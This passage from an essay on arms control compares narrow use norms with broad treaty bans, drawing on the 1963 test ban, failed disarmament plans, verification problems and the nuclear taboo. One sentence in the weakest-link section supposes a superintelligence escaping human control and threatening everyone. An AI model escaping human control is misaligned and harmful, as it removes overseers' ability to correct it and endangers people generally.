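A ban that moved the non-parties slightly more than 4 percent of the way would therefore do better. This low threshold helps explain why supporters of bans don't give up when major powers refuse to join. But q is an average weighted by capability, so if two states have most of the capability and ignore the ban, policy changes by many smaller non-parties will hardly raise it. Only the record of ban treaties, such as those on landmines and cluster munitions, can show whether an effect of this size is realistic.

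The threshold rises quickly if the members of the norm later agree to do more:

| Depth of the norm | Restraint from the norm | Influence on non-parties (q) that the ban must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.045 | None, since the ban is already ahead |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.042 |
| 0.2 | 0.18 | 0.137 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.421 |

Doubling the norm's depth from 0.1 to 0.2 more than triples the influence the ban needs over non-parties to match it. At a depth of 0.5, the ban would have to move non-parties more than 40 percent of the way towards giving up the technology, which is a lot to expect of a treaty they have rejected. If its members' share of capability rose from 5 to 9 percent, however, the ban would match the original norm of depth 0.1 without any influence over non-parties.

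The first row of the table is relevant to the Lima sentence, whose depth in 2024 may have been close to zero. The nuclear ban treaty has the opposite weakness, because it has no nuclear-armed members and so has no direct effect on arsenals. Both effects are very small today, so the comparison depends almost entirely on how much the treaty influences outsiders and whether the Lima sentence leads to a deeper commitment.

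Duration can also reverse the result. A norm that produces 0.09 a year but collapses in a crisis after five years adds up to 0.45, while a ban that produces 0.05 a year for twenty years adds up to 1. Economic theory gives some reason to take this possibility seriously. *A dynamic analysis of international environmental agreements under partial cooperation* models a choice between deep, long-lived agreements with few members and shallow, short-lived agreements with many. Chacha and Nussipov argue in *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements* that the trade-off affects the first agreement a group of states makes, but they expect it to be absent from follow-up agreements, which is more encouraging for those who want to start small. Neither work is about weapons, so whether a modest commitment can grow into a lasting norm has to be judged from the historical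 record.

### When one actor can cause the whole harm

Adding up states' restraint makes sense if each state's contribution does some good on its own, as it does when states cut pollution. But if a single actor can cause the whole harm by crossing a line, the total is the wrong measure, because the outcome depends on the least restrained actor. Economists call this a weakest-link problem.

The economist Scott Barrett has studied this problem in disease eradication. His *Economics of eradication vs control of infectious diseases* (2004) explains that health workers have to eliminate a disease everywhere at the same time, so success depends on the place with the least favourable conditions. For polio, he thought this might be Kano, in Nigeria. An earlier model in his *Global Disease Eradication* (2003) shows that coordination won't always be enough, even when the global benefits exceed the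 costs, and that eradication generally requires strong international institutions. Smallpox was the only disease eradicated up to that point, according to The New Republic's *Disease Eradication and the Role of International Organizations*.

A single failure could cause some of the disasters feared from weapons and AI. One mistaken launch by an automated system could start a nuclear war. A superintelligence that escaped human control could threaten everyone, whoever had built it. In the worked example, states with 95 percent of the capability remain outside the ban and states with 10 percent remain outside the norm. Either strategy fails if any state outside it can and will cross the line. Raising the norm's coverage to 99 percent would improve the sum but wouldn't prevent the disaster if one of the remaining states crossed the line.

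However, a narrow norm can work if only a few states are capable of the dangerous act it forbids and all of them join and comply. It can ask little else of them. A ban that those states rejected would not bind any state capable of the act, even if every other country joined. The narrow norm's advantage would shrink as the technology became cheaper and more actors acquired it.

Partial coverage may also help when the danger is a matter of chance. Suppose ten states each have an independent 10 percent chance of causing a disaster over some period. The chance that at least one does is about 65 percent. If a norm fully restrained nine of them, the chance would fall to 10 percent. But if the tenth state were determined to go ahead, restraining the other nine would not prevent the disaster.

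The comparison with disease is imperfect. A place where polio persists may lack money, clinics or security, which other governments can help provide. But the least restrained actor in a weapons race may be a rich state that is acting deliberately and can resist pressure.

### Limits that rivals cannot check

A state considering a demanding commitment must consider what would happen if it complied and a rival secretly did not. If one nuclear power destroyed its arsenal and another hid twenty warheads, the first would be at the second's mercy. A government might therefore accept disarmament if it could be sure its rivals would comply, and refuse it otherwise. A major power's refusal doesn't prove that it rejects the aim of a ban, though the difficulty of verification can also be an excuse for a government that wants to keep its weapons.

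The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s, which limited the size of warships, shows that the fear of cheating is reasonable. Downs and colleagues report that scholars regard it as the most ambitious arms control agreement ever made and the one with the most compliance problems. Two American aircraft carriers weighed close to 36,000 tons, above the limit of 33,000, and a Japanese cruiser exceeded its announced size by 20 percent. The United States failed to detect most of Japan's violations, and domestic politics kept it from responding effectively to many of those it knew about or suspected. So a state needs to be both able to detect cheating and willing to act on what it finds.

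Compliance depends heavily on what inspectors have to check. From 1954 governments tried to limit the amount of oil that tankers discharged at sea, but nobody could watch every tanker, and for more than twenty years discharges ran at least several times over the legal limit. In 1978 governments agreed to require separate tanks for ballast water. Officials could check for the tanks in port and detain a ship without the right certificate, which cost its operator about $20,000 a day. Compliance became almost perfect, even though the tanks were expensive and reduced the space for cargo.

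The rule on discharges resembles a narrow use norm, because it restricted what owners did with their ships but did not require them to change the ships. States give up little by accepting such a norm, because they keep the capability and can still respond if a rival breaks its promise. For nuclear launch, a government may not even need its rival to comply. It has its own reasons to fear that a faulty machine would start a war, so it might keep a human in charge whatever the other side did. It can then make the promise without asking for inspections.

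A ban on possession is easier to check than a limit on use in one respect, since inspectors can look for warheads, missiles and factories. But they need access to places that governments keep secret for military reasons, and missing a violation is much more dangerous. Major powers are therefore more likely to accept a limit if they could still defend themselves against a state that breaks it, even when they have little chance of detecting the violation.

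Some acts are both relatively easy to give up and detectable from far away. Nuclear tests in the atmosphere were an example in 1963, because the nuclear powers could continue testing underground and could detect a rival's atmospheric explosions without sending inspectors onto its territory.

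## Did partial test bans achieve more than plans for general disarmament?

The 1963 treaty banning atmospheric nuclear tests was the first agreement to regulate the nuclear competition between the United States and the Soviet Union. It achieved more than the previous seventeen years of plans to abolish nuclear weapons, and eventually armies, because it restricted testing while those plans removed no warheads. It is less clear whether the treaty delayed a full test ban, or how long later agreements will last.

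### Two plans to abolish the bomb

In 1946 the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons, and it offered to give them up on certain conditions. The offer began as a report by consultants, including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. They doubted that inspectors alone could stop a government from secretly making bombs. They wanted a UN agency to own the raw materials and run every activity with a military use, while countries kept their power plants. Bernard Baruch, the financier who represented the United States in the negotiations, presented a revised version on 14 June. He added "immediate and certain" punishment for violators, which no member of the Security Council could veto, according to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*.

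Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a simple ban. Governments would promise never to make or use atomic weapons, and would destroy any they had within three months of the treaty taking effect. Each country would punish violators under its own laws, and the Security Council veto would apply to all atomic matters. Measures to make sure everyone complied would come after the ban.

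Either plan would have required one side to take most of the risk first. Baruch's plan began with a survey of Soviet resources, and the United States would have kept its bombs until later stages. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, describe this as a "hidden U.S. veto", because Washington would have given up little early on and could have stopped the process halfway. Gromyko's plan would have disarmed the United States before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building a bomb, and the Soviet Union was in fact building one.

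On 31 December 1946 Baruch's plan won ten votes in the UN's atomic energy commission. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which in practice ended the plan. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. The world had fewer than 20 atomic bombs in 1947 and more than 10,000 nuclear weapons by 1959.

Better drafting would probably not have saved either plan. Zaidi and Dafoe think there were more than enough reasons for failure, including conflicts of interest around the world and growing mistrust. They argue that by the middle of 1946 the American and Soviet governments were both negotiating largely for propaganda. A Soviet diplomat privately told one of Baruch's aides that his government wanted to pursue its own policies without outside control. The United States was rapidly bringing its soldiers home and wanted the bomb as a counterweight to Soviet troops in Europe. The episode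 is therefore weaker evidence against comprehensive bans than it first appears, because neither government seriously tried to reach one.

### General and complete disarmament

Fifteen years later the two governments agreed on a comprehensive plan, at least on paper. John McCloy, President Kennedy's disarmament adviser, and the Soviet diplomat Valerian Zorin negotiated it over the summer of 1961. The United Nations' *Joint Statement of Agreed Principles for Disarmament Negotiations* (1961) commits both countries to the goal of "general and complete disarmament". States would disband their armed forces, destroy all weapons of mass destruction and the means of delivering them, close their military academies and stop military spending. They would keep only the non-nuclear forces needed for internal order and supply troops for a UN peace force.

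The McCloy–Zorin principles also seemed to resolve the disputes of 1946. Disarmament would proceed in stages with time limits, and a new stage would start only after a review confirmed that states had carried out the previous one. No stage could give any state a military advantage. Inspectors would have unrestricted access to all the places they needed to see, and no state could veto that access.

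The agreement was possible because both sides left out the hardest point. Zorin accepted the American draft except for one sentence about verification, and McCloy and Dean, in *Telegram From the Mission to the United Nations*, recommended deleting that sentence. They worried that keeping it would make the United States seem to be looking for an excuse to refuse. They also saw a chance to break what they called the Soviet "monopoly" on general and complete disarmament. Secretary of State Dean Rusk said the result was a statement of principles, not a disarmament plan.

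The deleted sentence concerned what inspectors could look for. In the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation, September 14, between McCloy and Zorin* (1961), Zorin accepts strict control of each disarmament measure but objects that anything further would be intelligence gathering. The Americans also wanted inspectors to look for hidden weapons. Suppose a country declares 100 missiles and destroys 30 in front of inspectors. If the inspectors can't look anywhere else, they can't tell whether the country has 70 left or 170. But if they can search the whole country, they also learn where the remaining missiles are, and an enemy could use that information to attack those missiles.

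| Plan | When nuclear weapons would go | Inspection | Veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch (1946) | In later stages, once international control was working | From the start, beginning with a survey of Soviet resources | None over punishment |
| Gromyko (1946) | Within three months | After the ban | Security Council veto over all atomic matters |
| McCloy–Zorin (1961) | In verified stages with time limits | In every stage, but the two sides disagreed about searches for hidden weapons | None over inspectors' access |

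In 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union brought detailed drafts to a disarmament conference in Geneva. Under an outline the United States submitted to the United Nations, the second of three stages could not begin until every militarily significant state had joined, so one important holdout could have blocked that stage for every country. China didn't have a seat at the conference. The talks never produced a treaty.

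One of the McCloy–Zorin principles did fit what happened next, because it allowed states to carry out individual measures early if they would help the full programme and form part of it.

### How a narrower deal became possible

For years each government had tied a test ban to something the other would refuse. The Soviet Union first proposed one in 1955, as part of a plan that would also have closed all foreign military bases. President Eisenhower supported a ban in 1957, but only with inspections and an end to the production of material for weapons. As late as September 1961, Zorin wanted one treaty to cover both testing and general disarmament. McCloy replied that a single item should not hold up everything else.

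Radioactive fallout gave governments a reason to treat testing separately from general disarmament. In 1954 debris from an American test in the Pacific fell on a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*. People blamed the debris for killing one fisherman and making several others ill, according to the encyclopedia entry *The Limited Test Ban Treaty*, and India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for an end to testing. The concern eventually reached the White House, and at an April 1962 meeting to approve new atmospheric tests, a note-taker recorded that everyone except Kennedy seemed to think "radiation in milk was no real problem". The Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII* adds that Kennedy wanted to finish the tests quickly and asked whether anyone might photograph the mushroom cloud.

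A conference of experts in 1958 concluded that a network of monitoring stations, with inspections where necessary, could verify a full test ban. This helped Eisenhower propose a pause in testing, which began that autumn and which the Soviet Union ended in 1961. During the pause, negotiators could not agree on inspections. Moscow wanted a treaty first and verification afterwards, as it had proposed in 1946.

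Underground tests were the main problem, because seismic stations could mistake a small one for an earthquake. The Americans therefore wanted to send inspectors to suspicious sites. In September 1961 Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, proposed a ban on atmospheric tests alone, without inspections. Moscow, which had just resumed testing, said it would accept only a full ban. India then asked the UN General Assembly to call for a full ban without inspections. The Kennedy administration answered that the right way to end testing was a treaty among the countries able to test. The nuclear powers later objected to Resolution 80/23 on similar grounds.

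The four countries with nuclear weapons carried out a record 178 tests in 1962. In October the Cuban missile crisis brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to nuclear war. As it ended, Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, wrote to each other about the need for arms control. In December Khrushchev offered to accept two or three inspections a year. He believed that Arthur Dean, the American negotiator, had suggested two to four. Dean insisted that he had said eight to ten, in informal conversations without an interpreter. Khrushchev also offered automatic seismic stations, but Kennedy's scientists said they would need far more.

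The governments never agreed on a number of inspections. On 2 July 1963 Khrushchev accepted the idea of a treaty that left out underground tests, and when American and British negotiators arrived in Moscow two weeks later, he refused to allow even one inspection. In *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 40*, one of the Americans recalls that the delegation telephoned Soviet geophysicists it knew who understood underground tests, but none of them answered. The negotiators turned to the narrower treaty. Leaving out underground tests removed the need for the inspections that worried the Kremlin, according to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*.

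The missile crisis probably helped to change Khrushchev's mind, but the United States and Britain had already drafted the text of a narrower treaty in August 1962, two months before the crisis. The Soviet Union accepted it the following July with two objections. To settle them, the Americans gave up an exception for peaceful explosions, and in return the Soviets accepted a clause that let members withdraw. The United States and the Soviet Union had also just finished a year of heavy testing, so they may have had less to lose by stopping atmospheric tests in 1963 than in 1961.

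To win the US military chiefs' support for the treaty, Kennedy also promised an extensive programme of underground tests and more money for the weapons laboratories.

### Clearer air and more underground tests

The three original parties exploded about 450 nuclear devices in the atmosphere before the treaty and have exploded none there since. France and China, which never joined, carried out roughly 70 more atmospheric tests. France stopped in 1974 and China in 1980. The average radiation dose from fallout peaked around 1963 and had fallen by more than 90 percent by the end of the century. Kimball and Boese consider this reduction in fallout the treaty's main purpose and main success.

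The effect on the arms race was much smaller. Roughly 1,500 nuclear tests, about three quarters of the total, took place underground, the great majority of them after 1963. France alone carried out 193 tests in French Polynesia between 1966 and 1996, some in the atmosphere and some underground, according to the *Frequently Asked Questions* of the CTBTO, the organisation that runs the monitoring system for the 1996 test ban. China became a nuclear power a year after the treaty, and India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea followed. The historian Richard Rhodes, quoted by the Nuclear Museum, thinks the treaty did little to limit the superpowers' arms race but slowed the spread of nuclear weapons by making tests much more expensive.

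The pause of 1958 to 1961 also covered underground tests, and it collapsed in less than three years, while the three parties to the 1963 treaty have kept it for more than sixty. This may be partly because the treaty, unlike the pause, was binding. But its narrower scope probably also helped it last, because countries could continue the arms race by developing new warheads underground without breaking the agreement.

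### Did the partial ban delay a full one?

Critics of the 1963 treaty argue that it removed the public's main reason to care about testing. Kimball and Boese partly agree, writing that by ending the most visible and offensive part of the arms race, the treaty unexpectedly weakened public pressure and government efforts for a full ban. Governments didn't complete one until 1996. The criticism is more serious because Kennedy's bargain with the military chiefs included more money for the tests the treaty still allowed.

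However, a full ban was not achievable in July 1963. Khrushchev had ruled out inspections, and the United States would not accept a full ban without them, because seismic stations could not reliably tell a small explosion from an earthquake. Nine years of alarm about fallout had not changed either position, and more protest would not have solved the detection problem.

The critics have a better case about later years. If atmospheric tests had continued, governments might have compromised on inspections in the 1970s, or agreed on a full ban as soon as monitoring improved. Nobody can show that they would have, but in 1991 the United States used the rules of the 1963 treaty to block the treaty's extension to underground tests. By then, at least for Washington, the limited treaty was no longer a step towards a full ban.

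The treaty's defenders reply that it helped bring about later agreements. The US State Department, also quoted by the Nuclear Museum, concedes that the treaty had little practical effect on the development of nuclear weapons but calls it an important precedent. A treaty banning nuclear weapons in orbit followed in 1967, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968. Both subjects were already under discussion in 1962, so the test ban did not start either discussion, but it may have made both treaties easier to negotiate by showing that Washington and Moscow could make a deal and keep it.

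The connection with the 1996 test ban is clearer. The 1963 treaty states that its exception for underground tests is "without prejudice" to a permanent ban on all tests (Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2016). The preamble to the 1996 treaty, published by the CTBTO, refers back to that aim. Supporters of a full ban could quote the 1963 promise, but governments acted on it only 33 years later, after the Cold War had ended.

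### From a cap on tests to a full test ban

The next limit on testing was also modest. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which capped underground tests at 150 kilotons, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. Designers could still test many new weapons at full strength. The treaty did not enter into force until 1990, but both governments said in the meantime that they would respect the cap.

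The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 banned nuclear tests of any size. President Clinton signed it, but the US Senate rejected it in October 1999 (Nikitin, 2016, *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*). By September 2026 it had 179 parties, The Korea Times reports, but it was still not in force. Even so, governments have largely observed it. North Korea is the only country known to have tested a nuclear weapon this century, most recently on 3 September 2017. India and Pakistan never signed the treaty but have stopped testing, according to the Arms Control Association.

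The fall from 178 tests in a single year to almost none complicates the case for narrow rules, because the partial ban mostly moved tests underground. Testing nearly stopped only around the time that governments agreed to ban every test. Yet this full ban was still much narrower than the disarmament plans of 1946 and 1961, and it suited countries that had already tested a great deal. The United States had carried out more than half of all nuclear tests, so a worldwide halt preserved its lead in test data.

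### How much was left in 2026

Russia weakened the ban on testing when it revoked its ratification in 2023, and the United States has since weakened it further, though neither has openly broken it so far. On 30 October 2025 President Trump ordered the "Department of War" to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Lewis and Stein (2025) point out in *A Return to Nuclear Testing* that the Department of Energy is responsible for nuclear tests. The order could have meant nuclear explosions or only missile tests.

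In February 2026 Christopher Yeaw, a senior State Department official, said the United States was ready to match secret low-yield nuclear tests by Russia and China. He accused China of setting off an explosion on 22 June 2020, probably inside a large underground cavity that would have muffled it. *US says will match alleged Chinese low-yield nuclear tests* (Tandon, 2026) reports that China called the allegations "outright lies". The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, found no conclusive evidence of an explosion. In March another official told the Senate that the government had not decided what a testing programme would look like, according to *State Dept* (Reuters, 2026).

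The dispute resembles the one negotiators avoided in 1963. The CTBTO's monitors can detect explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT, roughly a thirtieth of the Hiroshima bomb, but they may miss smaller ones. The 1996 treaty allows short-notice inspections only once it enters into force. The Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026) therefore proposes that nuclear powers agree on voluntary measures at their former test sites to show compliance. The United States is also trying to improve detection from a distance. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) describes an experiment with ordinary explosives that imitates a muffled nuclear test.

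The ban on atmospheric tests is holding up better. Yeaw defended a return to testing but said it would not mean atmospheric explosions like those of the 1950s, and the official who spoke to the Senate said nobody had discussed such tests. The United States could therefore abandon the 1996 ban and still keep the 1963 treaty.

Limits on the size of arsenals have fared worse. New START capped the United States and Russia at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. In September 2025 Russia offered to respect the caps for a year after the treaty expired, without verification. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* notes that Trump said the idea sounded good to him. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that the United States had still given no formal answer when the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Trump said he wanted a better treaty instead.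 The two countries did not reach an agreement even though the Russian offer was narrow, temporary and not legally binding.

A cap on warheads depends on the balance of power its negotiators designed it for. Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, lists American concern about China's growing arsenal among the main obstacles to extending New START, along with the war in Ukraine. A ban on atmospheric tests doesn't have to change when a third country builds more missiles, and the 1963 treaty has no expiry date, so governments don't have to renegotiate it.

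The Non-Proliferation Treaty also remains in force, with 191 parties, but they can no longer agree on how to advance it. Their review conference in May 2026 ended without a final document, the third failure in a row, after the conference president had tried four drafts. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) attributes the failure mainly to a paragraph about Iran's nuclear programme. When the president asked for agreement only on improving the review process, Russia, China and Iran blocked that too.

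## How did the norm against using nuclear weapons grow without a treaty banning their use?

The United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan in August 1945, and no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since. Fear of retaliation explains part of this record. Many political scientists also credit a nuclear taboo, the belief that using nuclear weapons is unthinkable or wrong rather than just unwise. If they are right, the taboo is probably the most important narrow use norm. But it fits poorly with a strategy of starting with rules that major powers will accept, because the United States spent much of the 1950s trying to get rid of the taboo, and many of the people who built it wanted to abolish the bomb.

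### What would count as evidence of a taboo

It is hard to explain why no country has used nuclear weapons in war since 1945, because any of several causes might have been enough to prevent it. *The Nuclear Taboo* (Tannenwald, 1999) begins with cases that deterrence explains poorly. For about ten years after 1945, the United States had either a nuclear monopoly or an overwhelming advantage, yet it did not use its bombs again. Britain did not use nuclear weapons against Argentina in 1982, and the Soviet Union did not use them to avoid defeat in Afghanistan. Countries without nuclear weapons have also attacked countries that had them, as China did when it fought American troops in Korea. They may have expected their opponents not to respond with nuclear weapons.

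Tannenwald compares four wars in which American leaders could have used nuclear weapons without fearing nuclear retaliation: Japan in 1945, Korea, Vietnam and the Gulf War of 1991. She draws on minutes and memoranda of officials' discussions, along with memoirs and interviews. If only material considerations mattered, officials would have discussed escalation, the number of bombs available and whether there were suitable targets. If a taboo mattered, some of them would also have mentioned it. Officials who believed that using the bomb was simply wrong might have said so without weighing the consequences, while others might have counted public or foreign outrage as a disadvantage. Tannenwald also looks at whether officials who wanted to use the weapon had to justify themselves, or whether those who objected did.

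The most convincing evidence of this kind comes from leaders who resented the taboo and complained about it in secret meetings, because they had little reason to exaggerate it to their own colleagues. Moral language in memoirs is weaker evidence, since retired officials like to appear principled. Tannenwald later expanded the argument into a book about the same four cases. Air University Press' review, *The Nuclear Taboo*, mentions that her interest in the subject began with her experiences of the anti-nuclear movement. That is a reason to compare her reading of the documents with those of sceptics.

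### From Hiroshima to the Gulf War

In 1945 American leaders saw little reason to treat the atomic bomb differently from other bombs. A single incendiary raid on Tokyo that March had killed 80,000 to 100,000 people, at least as many as the Hiroshima bomb killed immediately. The few officials with doubts had to make the case against using the atomic bomb, and they failed. In surveys after the war, at least 80 percent of Americans approved of the atomic bombings.

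During the Korean War, advocates of using nuclear weapons were already on the defensive. In November 1950, when President Truman gave the impression that he was considering atomic weapons, the British prime minister, Clement Attlee, rushed to Washington. A State Department official had warned that month that the world saw the bomb as a "peculiar monster", even where it would do no more damage than ordinary bombs. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, also objected on military grounds. The stockpile was small, they wanted to keep it for a war in Europe, and they saw few useful targets.

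Tannenwald finds her best evidence in the Eisenhower administration. Eisenhower took office in January 1953 and thought small atomic weapons might end the Korean War cheaply. By then the United States had more than 1,000 bombs, so scarcity was no longer an obstacle. Seven times that spring, his National Security Council discussed using them. On 31 March Eisenhower agreed with his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, that "the tabu which surrounds the use of atomic weapons would have to be destroyed". Dulles admitted that world opinion made it impossible to use an atomic bomb at the time, a remark the government kept secret until 1996. Neither man seems to have thought that using the bomb would be wrong.

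However, in May 1953 the council approved a plan to attack China if peace talks broke down, using atomic weapons among others. China accepted terms a few weeks later. The taboo had helped prevent a casual decision to use the bomb, but nobody knows whether it would have held if the talks had failed. Tannenwald acknowledges that luck contributed to the outcome.

Vietnam was a harder test of the norm, because the United States lost the war without using its nuclear weapons, even though ports, railways and supply routes offered plenty of targets. McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, later recalled that fear of Soviet or Chinese nuclear retaliation had mattered very little. Fear of a wider war with China did matter, although the Joint Chiefs thought the risk was smaller than their civilian superiors did. Robert McNamara, the secretary of defence, said he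 had privately advised both presidents never to use nuclear weapons first, even though official policy in Europe threatened first use.

In 1965, the weapons physicist Samuel Cohen described to State Department planners hypothetical weapons in which a nuclear explosion would drive metal projectiles, so that the target would suffer only conventional damage. In one version, the explosion would take place in the United States. The planners rejected all of them. Cohen concluded that they objected to setting off any nuclear explosive in war, wherever it happened and whatever it did to the target.

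President Nixon had fewer scruples about using nuclear weapons. In 1969 his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, planned a massive attack on North Vietnam that may have included nuclear strikes on supply routes. Nixon cancelled the attack after huge anti-war protests that October. The protesters opposed escalation in general, so the episode is only partly about nuclear weapons.

In the Gulf War, senior American leaders hardly considered using nuclear weapons. President George H. W. Bush decided in December 1990 that the United States would not use them even if Iraq attacked with chemical weapons. Asked about small nuclear weapons, his chief of staff reportedly said, "we just don't do things like that". But the United States may not have needed nuclear weapons, because its conventional forces were strong enough. Tannenwald replies that governments had developed conventional alternatives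 partly because nuclear weapons had become unacceptable. This is plausible for the long run, but it means we can't tell from the Gulf War alone whether the United States held back because of a taboo or a lack of need.

Tannenwald thinks the taboo may also have made destructive methods that it did not forbid easier to accept. In the same war, American officials pointed out that conventional weapons could do damage comparable to that of nuclear weapons without raising the same moral objections. The coalition destroyed much of Iraq's electricity and water supply, and many civilians later died of disease and shortages.

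### How nuclear weapons became different

Tannenwald (2005) traces the origins of the nuclear taboo in *Stigmatizing the Bomb*. Nuclear weapons had to acquire a stigma, so that having or using them would damage a state's standing. In 1945, the precedent of strategic bombing suggested that the bomb would become an ordinary weapon, while that of poison gas, which armies had used in the First World War, suggested that governments might come to treat the bomb as forbidden. American officials worried about the comparison with gas, and the head of the programme that built the bomb tried to play down reports of radiation sickness.

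Two early decisions helped set nuclear weapons apart from conventional ones. In 1946 Truman gave custody of the bombs to a civilian agency instead of the armed forces, and only the president could order their use. In August 1948 a UN commission adopted a definition of "weapons of mass destruction" that grouped atomic weapons with radioactive, chemical and biological ones. The phrase came from the great powers. Vannevar Bush, an American official, had drafted the original wording mainly with biological weapons in mind.

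Mass protest began soon afterwards. In 1950 some 500 million people signed a petition to ban nuclear weapons, which the communist-led World Peace Council had started in Stockholm. The petition served Soviet interests, since the United States depended more heavily on nuclear weapons, but it also appealed to many people who had no sympathy with Moscow. From 1954, alarm about fallout from hydrogen bomb tests set off a much wider movement. Scientists, churches and peace groups taught the public to see the bomb as a poison as well as an explosive. From the mid-1950s most Americans told pollsters that their country shouldn't use nuclear weapons first, well before most of their leaders agreed.

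The Eisenhower administration resisted the norm. From 1953 it included nuclear weapons in military planning so that commanders could treat them as available like other munitions, and Dulles campaigned publicly against what he called a "false distinction" between nuclear and conventional weapons. In 1957 he argued that new designs could confine the damage to chosen targets. Western governments also monitored peace groups and suppressed information about radiation. The campaign failed, and in 1958 Eisenhower told Dulles that up to two-thirds of the world and half of American opinion opposed their policy.

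States without nuclear weapons kept up pressure against them at the United Nations. The General Assembly's first resolution, in January 1946, set up a commission to propose how to eliminate atomic weapons. After decolonisation gave non-aligned states a majority, they passed resolutions from 1961 onwards that called for a ban on using nuclear weapons and compared their use with crimes against humanity. The United States voted against these resolutions, but they still influenced its policy. In the 1960s American arms control officials recommended promising not to use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear states, partly to fend off demands for a broader pledge never to use them first, which Washington refused to make.

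The norm also grew because each crisis that passed without a nuclear attack made later use harder to justify, whatever the original reason for restraint. Some generals understood this at the time. One of them, K. D. Nichols, wanted to use atomic weapons against China in 1952 to show that the United States would use anything in its arsenal. Newly appointed Joint Chiefs later worried about the precedent Korea had set.

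Leaders' convictions mattered too. On 10 August 1945, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki, Truman ordered a halt to further atomic attacks once he had seen reports of what the bombs had done. In the 1960s McNamara and Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, blocked the development of small nuclear weapons and introduced electronic locks against unauthorised launch. Chance played a part in who held office when, and Tannenwald suggests that if Eisenhower had been president before Truman, the taboo might have developed very differently or not at all.

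This history partly supports both sides of the debate about strategy. The campaigners who demanded abolition didn't get it, and the restraint that lasted concerns only use, which supports the case for narrow norms. But while Biden and Xi themselves proposed the norm of human control over nuclear launch, the major powers did not propose the norm against nuclear use, and the largest of them fought it for years. The more moderate rule available in the 1950s would have allowed small, accurate nuclear weapons. It would have suited Washington better, but it would have weakened the distinction between nuclear and conventional weapons that now protects against nuclear use. Tannenwald credits the norm to a combination of protest, Soviet propaganda and UN diplomacy, and the absolutists' contribution can't be measured. Without their demands, though, the nuclear powers would have had much less to resist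 or accommodate.

### The treaties around the norm

No global treaty outlawed the use of nuclear weapons until the nuclear ban treaty of 2017. The norm against using them grew without a treaty only in this limited sense, because several other agreements supported it. One was the 1963 test ban, which further set nuclear weapons apart from other weapons.

| Year | Agreement or ruling | What it meant for nuclear use |
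|---|---|---|
| 1967 | Nuclear-weapon-free zone in Latin America | The first legal restriction that the United States accepted on its right to use nuclear weapons |
| 1968 | Non-Proliferation Treaty | Most members may not acquire nuclear weapons, so fewer governments are able to use them |
| 1972 | US–Soviet treaty limiting missile defences | Both countries stayed open to retaliation, which made a first strike irrational |
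| 1978 | Promises by nuclear powers to non-nuclear members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty | Political commitments not to attack these countries with nuclear weapons |
| 1996 | Advisory opinion of the World Court | Use is "generally" unlawful, but the court could not decide about extreme cases of self-defence |
| 2017 | Nuclear ban treaty | Members may never use nuclear weapons, but no nuclear-armed state is a member |

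These agreements did not make nuclear use illegal in every case. According to Tannenwald, they narrowed the circumstances in which a government could defend using nuclear weapons and added places where it would have to defend that use. The norm also made the agreements easier to accept, since leaders who already regarded nuclear weapons as a last resort had less to lose by signing. The United States had already gone more than twenty years without using a nuclear weapon when it accepted its first legal restriction.

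### Prudence as an alternative explanation

Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford University, prefers to call the pattern of non-use a tradition. He thinks leaders have avoided using nuclear weapons mainly because they feared the long-term consequences, including setting a precedent for others. T. V. Paul, a political scientist at McGill University, has also described a tradition of non-use that rests largely on prudence and concern for reputation. Unlike deterrence alone, this view can explain restraint towards countries without nuclear weapons. For example, a president might not use them against a weak enemy for fear of encouraging a stronger one to use them later.

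The evidence that prudence kept American leaders from using nuclear weapons varies from war to war. Tannenwald finds little sign that leaders in the 1950s worried about showing that the weapons were usable, though they often talked about public revulsion. During the Vietnam War, officials worried about unpredictable long-term consequences. By 1991 such fears were hard to separate from moral concerns, because officials mentioned them together.

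The disagreement over whether prudence or morality explains leaders' restraint is partly about labels. Nixon was being prudent when he avoided an outcry, but there would have been no outcry to avoid if other people had not thought nuclear use was wrong. This kind of restraint is less reliable than a leader's own moral objection, because a leader who fears only the reaction may still go ahead if he expects to keep the attack secret or persuade the public.

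The two explanations also imply different outcomes after a nuclear attack. A single violation could end a tradition that depends on others keeping to it, whereas a taboo can survive violations, as the taboo on child abuse does. Tannenwald thinks the nuclear norm is closer to a taboo but more fragile than most taboos, because a nuclear attack would be very public and the community of states is small and has few ways to contain the damage. She thinks states might treat a nuclear attack by terrorists as an aberration and end up with a stronger norm. A deliberate attack by a major power would be much more dangerous, and other governments would need to respond strongly to preserve the norm.

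### What survey experiments show

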